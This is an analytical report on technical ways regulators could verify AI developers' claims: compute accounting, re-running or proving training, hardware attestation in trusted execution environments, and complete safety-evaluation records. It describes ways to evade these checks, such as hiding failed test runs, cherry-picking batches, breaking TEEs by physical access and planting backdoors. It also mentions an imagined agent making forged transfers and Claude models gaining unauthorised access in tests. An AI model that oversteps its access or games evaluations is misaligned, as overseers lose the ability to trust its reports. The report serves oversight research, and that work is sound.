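A developer that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check, so deleting the data does not help it pass. Choosing records at random also keeps the number of checks small here. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, *n* checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 1% of its records, and about 3,000 for one that falsifies 0.1%, however many records there are.

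Cankaya and the FlexHEG team, Petrie and colleagues, disagree about whether rivals could trust the same chip. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let every party inspect the manufacturing. Cankaya would abandon shared chips, because researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya is probably right about hostile states. The disagreement matters less when a regulator investigates a company in its own country, since few companies could secretly alter a chip during manufacture.

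Cankaya invites corrections to the draft, and much of the system it describes does not exist yet. Engineers would still have to build the comparison between computers belonging to parties that distrust each other, and have specialists attack it. Cankaya's target is to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Baker and colleagues estimate that a sensor or tap for every chip would mean manufacturing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

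Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the number of chips that need close attention. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering questions in text, but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a cable.

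### Smaller runs on larger fleets

In 2023, it looked safe to assume that large models need many chips for a long time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt how much longer that will hold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high, so anyone who accounts for compute from published information alone risks overstating it.

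backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post adds that the figure includes post-training, and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough, or already are. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Nesov is right about the wording, but some models that advanced the frontier were still below 10^26, and the worry applies to those.

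Developers' total computing has meanwhile grown. The cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 289 days at 40% utilisation to do 10^26 operations, and a verifier could hardly miss a gap that long. A developer with a million such chips could do this in under three days, using 0.8% of its capacity for the year. A 6% error in that developer's accounts for the year would be about 7.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for seven such runs. With a fleet that large, a verifier could use compute accounting to confirm that the developer was broadly using its chips as it claimed, but could easily miss a model of the size Kaplan describes.

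Random checks of individual records can be more precise than power meters. If every record stood for the same amount of work, 10,000 checks would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.03% of the million-chip fleet's work for the year, or about 4 × 10^24 operations, was falsely reported. These checks require taps that capture everything, which nobody has yet built for this purpose. Baker and colleagues never expected a fixed limit to last, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models for a time so that governments can prepare before the same capabilities become cheap.

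Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is an argument for Dean and Larsen's approach. Better algorithms come partly from experiments that use chips, so a verifier who tracks the share of computing that goes to research may learn more than one who waits for a single very large training run.

Some developers are considering pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, as an alternative to counting operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, while listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But developers measure and report loss themselves, as they do operations, and a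 verifier would have to run the model to confirm the figure.

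## Re-running training and mathematical proofs of training

Training a model on forbidden data takes as many chip-hours as training it on permitted data, so compute accounting cannot distinguish the two. To find out whether a model came from the data and code its developer declared, a verifier has to check the computation itself, either by repeating parts of it (re-execution) or by asking the developer for a mathematical proof that the training followed the declared procedure.

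### Repeating segments of a training run

Training software adjusts the weights in steps, each using one batch of examples. The new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch and the settings. A verifier who has a checkpoint from the middle of a run can therefore start there and repeat a few hundred steps without redoing the earlier ones.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure. They were thinking mainly of disputes over who owns a model, but it would suit a regulator as well:

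1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
2. It signs and timestamps the record.
3. The verifier checks that the run started where the developer says it did.
4. The verifier chooses some segments between checkpoints, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the steps.
5. If the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, the segment passes.

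The hashes let the developer keep the data private until the verifier asks for a particular batch. Jia and colleagues propose re-running the segments in which the weights changed most, since honest training tends to change them in small steps.

Without the check on the starting point, a short, genuine record of training that began from somebody else's finished model would pass. A new model starts from random weights, and a standard statistical test can detect weights that are no longer random. In the experiments, the test detected the change after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other. A developer that started from an earlier model must also supply a proof for that model and any model before it.

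The experiments used two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps on 50,000 small pictures. One checkpoint per pass through the pictures was enough for the comparison. Engineers commonly save that many anyway, so the developer needed few extra resources.

The verifier's costs can be much higher. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the records of ten are false. A verifier choosing segments at random would have to re-run about 260 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. If the model cost $100 million to train, the audit would cost about $26 million. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* that a government that re-ran everything would need as much computing power as all the developers it supervised combined.

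Choi and colleagues wanted a check that would need less computation and also establish which data the developer had used. Their method, proof-of-training-data, adds two ideas to re-execution. The first is to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

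The other idea relies on the fact that a model does slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen. The verifier samples the examples that the developer says it used in a segment and measures the next checkpoint's errors on that sample. If the checkpoint does no better on the sample than on data held back from training, the segment is suspicious. The test only requires running the model, which takes less computing than training it, so the verifier can test every segment. When the sample is 1% of the data, the tests take 1.3% as much computing as the training did, not counting the computing needed to re-run suspicious segments.

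The team tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The tests exposed records that joined two different runs, and segments that had skipped as little as 5% of their declared data. Undeclared data caused an unusually large change in the weights when it made a segment 50% longer, or only 5% longer if the data was of a different kind, such as computer code in a run on web pages.

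The tests cannot detect small additions to the training data, so they cannot yet reveal most copyright violations. They also leave a serious gap in post-training because they do not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model has yet to produce.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that published work has found weaknesses in early proof-of-learning schemes, which could accept false records that took little compute to produce. Choi and colleagues claim that their tests catch every kind of false record known from that literature, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of this and present the tests as an initial proposal.

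### Why two honest runs differ

Chips store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round each result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, it rounds the result back to −65,504 because the format cannot represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of chip combine the parts in different orders. The same short multiplication gave 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another.

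Such differences build up over a run, so the verifier has to compare short segments. Jia and colleagues measured the differences against the distance between two models trained independently. When they repeated a single step, the result was off by about 0.1% of that distance, but when they repeated the whole run with the same data, order and starting weights, it was off by about 95%.

It also explains why step 5 needs a tolerance. The verifier has to make the tolerance wide enough to allow honest differences, so it cannot detect any smaller change. Even a small change can matter. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A tolerance would also be awkward in court, because a dishonest developer could blame the hardware for a mismatch and an honest one might struggle to prove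 that the hardware caused it.

If repeated runs matched exactly, the verifier could compare hashes. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, produced exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip. They trained at a higher precision than the model needed, rounded after each operation, and logged the direction of rounding in close cases so that an auditor could copy it. An image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million both came out identical on all three types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

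An exact match also makes disputes easier to settle. The developer and the auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they work down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A court's expert then only has to re-run the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to find out who is wrong. A developer that refuses to answer within a set time fails the audit.

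In 2026 researchers pursued exact repetition in two different ways. Badash and colleagues developed a method that requires no change to the developer's training. They worked out how three Nvidia chip designs add and round, then wrote software that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. These multiplications make up most of the work in training. Every result matched the chips' output bit for bit, including for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The auditor only needs to know which chip the developer used. But an ordinary processor is far slower than an AI chip, so this approach is better suited to spot checks than to repeating long segments of training.

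Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn changed the training instead. Training their language model, Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, involves performing every operation in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary machine and should get exactly the same result. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, and hopes that many independent auditors will divide the steps among themselves. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software. By the usual rule of thumb, it took about 4 × 10^21 operations; the EU's threshold is some 2,600 times higher. The arithmetic library used for the training is proprietary, and a sceptical verifier would want to inspect that too.

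Exact repetition adds much less overhead if the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its training repeatable to find faults and investigate instability. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. Because repeatable training helps with debugging, developers may adopt it even if no regulator asks for it.

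Checks on finished models also look promising. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs whenever the chip type, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a tractable engineering problem. That seems right if the verifier can get the same chips, which should be easy while they are on sale. The chips may be hard to find for a lawsuit ten years later, and software that imitates them would then be more useful.

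### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running training requires the developer to show its data, code and weights to somebody. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes, but the developer would still have to supply the files on a secure cluster. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

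For training, the developer would prove a statement roughly like "I have data matching this hash, and the declared procedure turns that data and these starting weights into weights matching that other hash." The developer first commits to the secret numbers, much as it would by publishing a hash. Software then translates the computation into a huge set of equations that the numbers satisfy only if every step is correct. The proof combines these equations so that an error in any one would almost certainly show up when the verifier checks a few random points.

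The finished proof is short and quick to check, but it is slow to make because every multiplication in the training run adds to the equations. Researchers have therefore proved only small pieces of training. One proof in the table, from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), does not cover any part of training.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
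| One pass over 262,144 examples | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 72 seconds or more | Srivastava and colleagues |
| One training step | Simplified VGG-11, an image model with 10 million weights | 22 minutes, or about 15 | Srivastava and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights | Language model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
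| The model's score on a text of 512 tokens | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured | Liang and colleagues |

The training runs in *Proof-of-Learning* were 78,000 steps long. At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of that length would take more than two years. Srivastava and colleagues took six seconds to train and audit one step of the image model by re-execution. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that a full proof would multiply the cost of training the largest models by about 500,000.

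Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving something easier. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses, the developer cannot tune the model to the text. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. Such a proof could tie a test score to a particular set of weights without revealing them. But two models trained on very different data could get the same score, so the proof is no evidence of where the weights came from.

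### A blueprint for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training are impractical only because earlier systems tried to prove every operation. In June 2026 they published a blueprint that would prove a random sample instead:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the starting weights and the data.
2. During training, its chips compute Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step. Independent network taps hash the traffic between machines.
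3. An auditor picks a step, a part of the model and about 4,600 random entries from the results.
4. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves, in zero knowledge, that those entries are correct and match what it committed to earlier.

The auditor never sees the model's design or its weights. The proofs could also include a running total of operations, which would let a developer show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.

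If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a sample of this size will miss all of them about once in 10^20 attempts, but if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, it will miss them all about 63% of the time. An auditor worried about small deviations would have to take much larger samples or repeat the check many times.

The projected cost to the developer is about 2–10% of the training budget for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of that pays for making training exactly repeatable, and this part of the projection is based on a model almost 60 times smaller. Storing the weights costs little by comparison, although each copy takes about 810 gigabytes and the plan keeps the latest 100.

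Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. Nobody has built the system yet, and the blueprint lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. According to the blueprint, nobody has demonstrated this. That appears to contradict the proof for the image model with 10 million weights, unless the claim is about proofs of the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, which earlier systems only approximated. If the backpropagation proof is infeasible, the team would have to redesign the protocol.

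The first version would also cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres would both need further work. So even if the project finishes on time, it would probably be of little help to an investigator trying to find out how training led OpenAI's agents to behave as they did in July 2026.

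### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training applies to one set of weights. If the developer trains those weights further without declaring it, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the model that people use. The verifier can compare the hash in the proof with the hash of the model in service, but needs independent evidence of which model that is. Chips that sign statements about the software they run are one possible source. Compute accounting could also miss a short round of fine-tuning, though the verifier would still need such accounting to detect models that the developer never declared.

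The proof also does not show that the developer had the right to use the data. Whether it had a licence for a book depends on a contract, which cannot be verified by a calculation on the book's text. For dangerous content, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a publicly known classifier flags less than a set share of a random sample of the data. This could work for material that is common in the dataset and easy to recognise, but a sample can easily miss a few documents among billions.

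Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing a model's training does not remove its biases. It does show an auditor which data could have caused them, so an investigator would not have to argue with the developer over whether the files are genuine. Someone would still have to read the data and test the model, because a dataset with no obvious problems can produce a model that behaves badly.

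## Hardware attestation

A regulator who wants to know which model a company is running could ask for the hash of its weights, but the company could send the hash of any model. With attestation, a component inside the chip signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded, using a key that the machine's owner cannot read. Although the verifier has to trust the chip, researchers have used such statements to certify a model's test scores with far less computing than zero-knowledge proofs need, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

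### From a key in the chip to an approved list

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the necessary parts as they exist on Nvidia's H100. The process has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware upwards, and links the hashes in a chain. Engineers call the result a measurement.
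3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and that number, which shows that the report is not a copy of last month's.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's public key to check that a genuine chip signed the report, then compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

The list of approved measurements needs as much care as the chip. A measurement is only a hash, so someone has to examine the software it identifies. If a regulator approved a faulty test program, the attestation reports would still be valid, but the test would be faulty. The list also has to be kept up to date, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out.

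Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the administrator. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Without this isolation, an administrator could alter the program after the machine had measured it. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing".

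### What current AI chips offer

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists TEEs on three generations of the company's AI chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. With TEEs on, the chips run at up to 98% of normal speed. The protection can cover several chips together, so Ansari's April 2026 description of it as limited to one chip at a time, which would rule out large models, is out of date. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode that joins eight Hopper chips in one protected virtual machine, and the Vera Rubin system puts 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors inside a single protected boundary. Vera Rubin is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

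Large training runs need many more chips than that. The 1,024-chip cluster behind *Olmo 3* would fill 15 Vera Rubin racks, and the leading developers use far larger ones. In the summary of a conference talk that June, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, mentioned a method for attesting several machines at once. They also listed open problems: manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, and the standards for deciding which reports to accept have gaps. It is also hard to bind dozens of separate parts into one system so that the verifier can be sure the parts responding to it are the ones doing the work.

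Other manufacturers' chips offer less support for attestation than Nvidia's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) notes that Google's AI chips do not yet support trusted execution environments (TEEs). Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and OpenAI has agreed to add chips from AMD and Broadcom, so a verifier would have to handle several security designs at a single developer.

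Nvidia built these products to let a developer hide its weights from the company that owns the data centre, or a bank hide its data from a cloud provider, rather than for oversight. In one arrangement, Nvidia keeps a model encrypted until the machine passes attestation and a separate server releases the decryption key. The attestation is meant to convince the developer. A regulator could use the same hardware to check on the developer, but someone would have to write and approve the software for that. Nvidia warns that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

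### Three claims that need different evidence

In the imagined payment test, an agent made a forged transfer in six of 40 runs, and the regulator received a log of only the other 34. Suppose the developer had run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE). If people who recommend attestation said that the regulator could now trust the result, they could mean any of three things.

| Claim | In the payment test | What supports it |
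|---|---|---|
| This code ran | A genuine chip loaded the approved test program | Ordinary attestation |
| This code ran on this model and data | The program tested the model with this hash and produced these results | Attestation, if the program also hashes its inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in the signed report |
| Nothing else ran | There were no other runs | Attestation on every chip, all the time, with a way to reveal missing reports |

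Baker and colleagues use the term "workload certificate" for a signed report that ties a result to the code, model and data that produced it. Such certificates would have helped METR, which had to accept OpenAI's word that its transcripts were unredacted. If approved software in a TEE had written and signed the transcripts, METR could have checked the signatures. A certificate is harder to produce when the developer is uncooperative, because the software has to confirm that the data the developer labels as the model is the model. Baker and colleagues regard this as an open research problem.

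A developer that can produce certificates can also throw some away. The 34 certificates for the successful runs would still be genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make a missing certificate visible:

- The chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued, and the verifier compares this with the number received.
- The chip holds the certificates in its memory and proves that nobody has switched it off since.
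- Each certificate includes the chip-hours used, so that compute accounting shows whether the certificates cover all the work.
- The chip slows down unless the verifier confirms that it has received the certificates.

The secure count would be the most useful of these for a test too small for compute accounting. If the count is 40 and there are only 34 certificates, six are missing. The count works only if the owner cannot turn off the software that keeps it, and on today's hardware the owner often can. It also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

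### An experiment with attested audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a system for proving that a particular model got a particular score. They wanted to let a developer keep its weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor keep its test questions secret from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them. An audit goes as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and questions.
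2. A fresh TEE starts and attests to its software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then send the model and the test in encrypted form.
4. The TEE decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
5. It signs a statement that links the hashes to one overall score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

When people later use the model, it would run in another TEE that confirms the hash and attaches a signed statement to each answer. The statement would link the question, the answer, the model and its audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use these statements in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

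They tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE on ordinary processors, with the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They compressed each weight to four bits so that the model would fit into the available memory. They then gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | Compressed model in the TEE | Compressed model on the same number of ordinary cores | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
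|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE hardly affected the scores. Accuracy fell mainly because the model was compressed, and the compressed model did about as badly outside the TEE. Cost and speed were much bigger problems. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio between the graphics chip and ordinary cores without a TEE. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent would need more than 12 days to write two million tokens, so nobody could have run a test like OpenAI's this way. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on AI chips with TEEs, and Nvidia's speed figures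 suggest it could fall further.

They also note that everyone involved has to trust Amazon, that the system suits small sets of carefully chosen questions, and that it does not stop users from extracting information about the model through its answers. The single score is also a drawback for an investigator, because it contains none of the agent's actions or reasoning. The auditor does know how many audits took place, because it has to load its questions into a new TEE for each one. But it would not know about tests the developer ran privately beforehand, or how the developer chose which of them to report.

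### Certificates for training

The same idea can link a finished model to its training data. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Mithril Security, a start-up, published a working demonstration named AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that most servers already have (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). The module measures the machine's software at start-up, then binds together hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting weights. Because the module sits on the server's main board, the AI chips do not need their own attestation features.

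Checking such a certificate takes almost no computing, unlike re-running parts of the training. But the developer has to produce the certificate during training. If it did not, a verifier two years later cannot obtain one, but can still re-run parts of the training if the developer kept the checkpoints.

Aguirre and Millet's module worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's cloud and with public data. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resisted tampering, so their claim that it offers "irrefutable proof of model provenance" is too strong. The certificate shows only which data went into training. They also suggest that a verifier could confirm that the training data contained no copyrighted material and that training introduced no backdoor, but they acknowledge that their project does not detect deliberately corrupted data.

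### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. In September, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated another 20 that apply to models in use. The ratings most relevant to attestation are these:

| Mechanism | Rating | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now | April |
| Remote attestation using existing commercial TEEs | Near-term | April |
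| Remote attestation that withstands a hostile state with physical access | Needs research | April |
| Attesting to workloads on AI chips, to a standard suitable for regulation | Needs research | April |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | April |
| Running a model for users in a TEE, with attestation | Near-term, about 2–3 years | September |
| A certificate for each output | Needs research, about 5–10 years | September |

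The two papers' ratings of TEEs differ because they cover different uses. The April rating is for evidence good enough for a regulator or treaty body, including evidence about training, and it rests partly on the one-chip limit that Nvidia has since removed. The September rating is for running a finished model, which needs far fewer chips than training. Ansari found that the obstacle to this use was commercial. The hardware exists, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer attested answers through their main services for developers.

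These ratings are one researcher's informed judgement. For the September paper, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing on five and giving more pessimistic ratings for the other two. One of those two was signing an agent's reasoning and tool use, which Ansari rated as deployable now because Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning. But the companies make these signatures on their own servers, mainly so that their systems can recognise the reasoning later, so the signatures would not help a verifier who doubted the company.

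Some organisations have gone beyond demonstrations. The UK AI Security Institute has used TEEs to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure offers a preview of confidential AI services, that Anthropic has published a design, and that several smaller companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, already run such services for customers. The pilot is the closest of these to what an investigator needs, but Anthropic took part voluntarily and was not under investigation.

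### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation still requires the verifier to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly, kept its signing keys safe and did not vouch for a key that belongs to no real chip. In the Cambridge experiment the manufacturer was Amazon, which also supplies AI developers. A regulator investigating one of Amazon's large customers might reasonably want independent confirmation of Amazon's attestation.

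Schnabl and colleagues reply that an audit can run separately on several manufacturers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This strengthens the evidence but weakens confidentiality, since a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the model or the test questions. Baker and colleagues suggest making chip designs open and taking apart a random sample of chips to check that they match. They would also let the verifier, instead of the manufacturer, approve the chip's basic software. Rival states might need all of this, but a regulator overseeing a domestic company would probably need much less.

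Ageing cryptography is a harder problem. Ansari notes that some of a TEE's cryptography is built into the hardware, so replacing a broken method can mean replacing the chip. Reports signed with the old method would need the same protection as other ageing signatures, so a regulator should file each report's hash when the report arrives.

### When the suspect owns the machine

In 2025, separate groups of researchers used physical access to machines to break the protections of several commercial TEEs, including recent ones from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat attestation on Nvidia's AI chips, because it relies on Intel and AMD processors. In its notice *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Intel repeated its position that its products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in a security bulletin the same day and said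 it planned no fix.

The manufacturers do fix other flaws. AMD released fixes for one that a malicious administrator could have exploited through software, and in December 2025 it fixed another that required physical access, although it considered that flaw outside the product's scope. A verifier can reject machines without the latest fixes, because the attestation report includes the software version. But a report from before a fix may lose much of its value once the flaw becomes known.

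Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a company that rents servers, since the cloud provider guards the building. But a developer that owns its data centre also guards it. If that developer is under investigation, a verifier cannot tell from a valid attestation report alone whether the approved software ran or someone interfered with the machine.

Ansari replies that the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering costs more than complying and leaves traces that an inspector can find, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors work to. Ansari also expects companies, unlike states, to rely mostly on software tricks. That may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies several times, and any large AI developer could afford to do the same. Inspections are a better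 answer, and Baker and colleagues propose random checks for tampering and cameras that would reveal interference. Both are practical for the few machines that run an audit, but much less so for a million chips.

The Cambridge design also allows the audit to run on a third party's servers, so the developer under investigation would have no physical access to the machine that produces the evidence. The developer would then have to worry about the third party stealing its weights, which is closer to the problem that manufacturers built TEEs to solve.

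### Older chips

Many chips now in use lack these features or have versions with known flaws, and manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that new governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware does not yet have full governance features, and recommends combining attestation with institutional checks.

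This is a strong objection to any scheme that must attest to everything a developer does. It matters much less for an audit, which needs only enough modern chips to run one model. A regulator could require attested audits now and monitor older chips with devices attached outside them.

### Surveillance and remote control

A chip that can prove what it is running could also help a government monitor its users or switch it off. Ansari discusses designs in which chips stop working without a regularly renewed licence, or outside an approved country. Countries that import their chips, mostly from American companies, have good reason to object to such designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, works with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari also cites warnings that oppressive governments could misuse registries of chip owners, and that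 monitoring could expose trade secrets and private data.

Design choices can reduce some of these risks. Baker and colleagues would limit the output of a check to a few bits, such as "pass" or "fail", and monitor only very large users of computing power. Where chips need licences, withholding one could require the approval of several parties. Alternatively, the developer could issue its own licences while the verifier watched, which would give the verifier information but no veto.

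The objection is much stronger against licences than against attestation alone. A regulator that receives an attested test score learns one number and gains no control over the machine. But both uses rely on the same keys and start-up software, so a government could demand attestation first and add licences later through a software update. A law requiring attested audits could prevent this by banning the use of the same features to disable a chip.

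## Records of safety evaluations

A regulator could receive a test score signed by a genuine chip and still not know what the score means, because that depends on how the developer set up the test. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If a task counts as passed when the agent succeeds at least once in five attempts, the expected score is 99.97%. If the agent has to succeed all five times, the expected score is 33%.

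### What an evaluation record must contain

A good record lets someone else repeat the test and interpret the result. A record of the imagined payment test, in which an agent sometimes makes a forged transfer, might contain the following.

| Item | Entry for the payment test |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, and the standing instructions given to the model |
| Safeguards | Fraud filter off, activity monitor on |
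| Tools | Simulated payment system and email, no internet |
| Limits | 30 minutes and 200,000 tokens per run |
| Attempts | 40 runs, with no earlier batches |
| Scoring rule | A run fails if the agent submits the transfer |
| Logs | All 40 transcripts, with error messages and the scorer's decisions |

Small differences in these entries can change a score a lot. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and nine others, collects examples. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million, so a low score under a lower token limit was weak evidence that they lacked the skill. Researchers raised the score on another hacking test by 10% by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in a third test understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

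The reader also needs to know what the agent was told, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) reports that the agents in a test of 40 hacking challenges knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but were not explicitly told that they were being evaluated.

Developers usually switch off a model's protective filters when they test its hacking ability. This measures what the model could do if the filters failed, while a test with the filters on measures the product that customers use. Both tests are worth doing, but a developer could mislead a regulator by presenting the results of one as results of the other.

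Engineers can also get the setup wrong without noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the internet, so anyone who relied on the written setup would have mistaken a real intrusion for an exercise.

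### The best of five valid runs

In the original payment test, the developer left six failures out of its log. It could mislead the regulator just as well with a complete log. Suppose its engineers run the 40-run test five times on the same model, and the agent refuses to make the forged transfer 32, 34, 33, 37 and 34 times. The developer requires at least 36 refusals, or 90%, before launch. It sends the regulator only the log of the fourth test, which is complete, unaltered and accurately scored. The refusal rate in that log is 92.5%, but over all 200 runs it is 85%.

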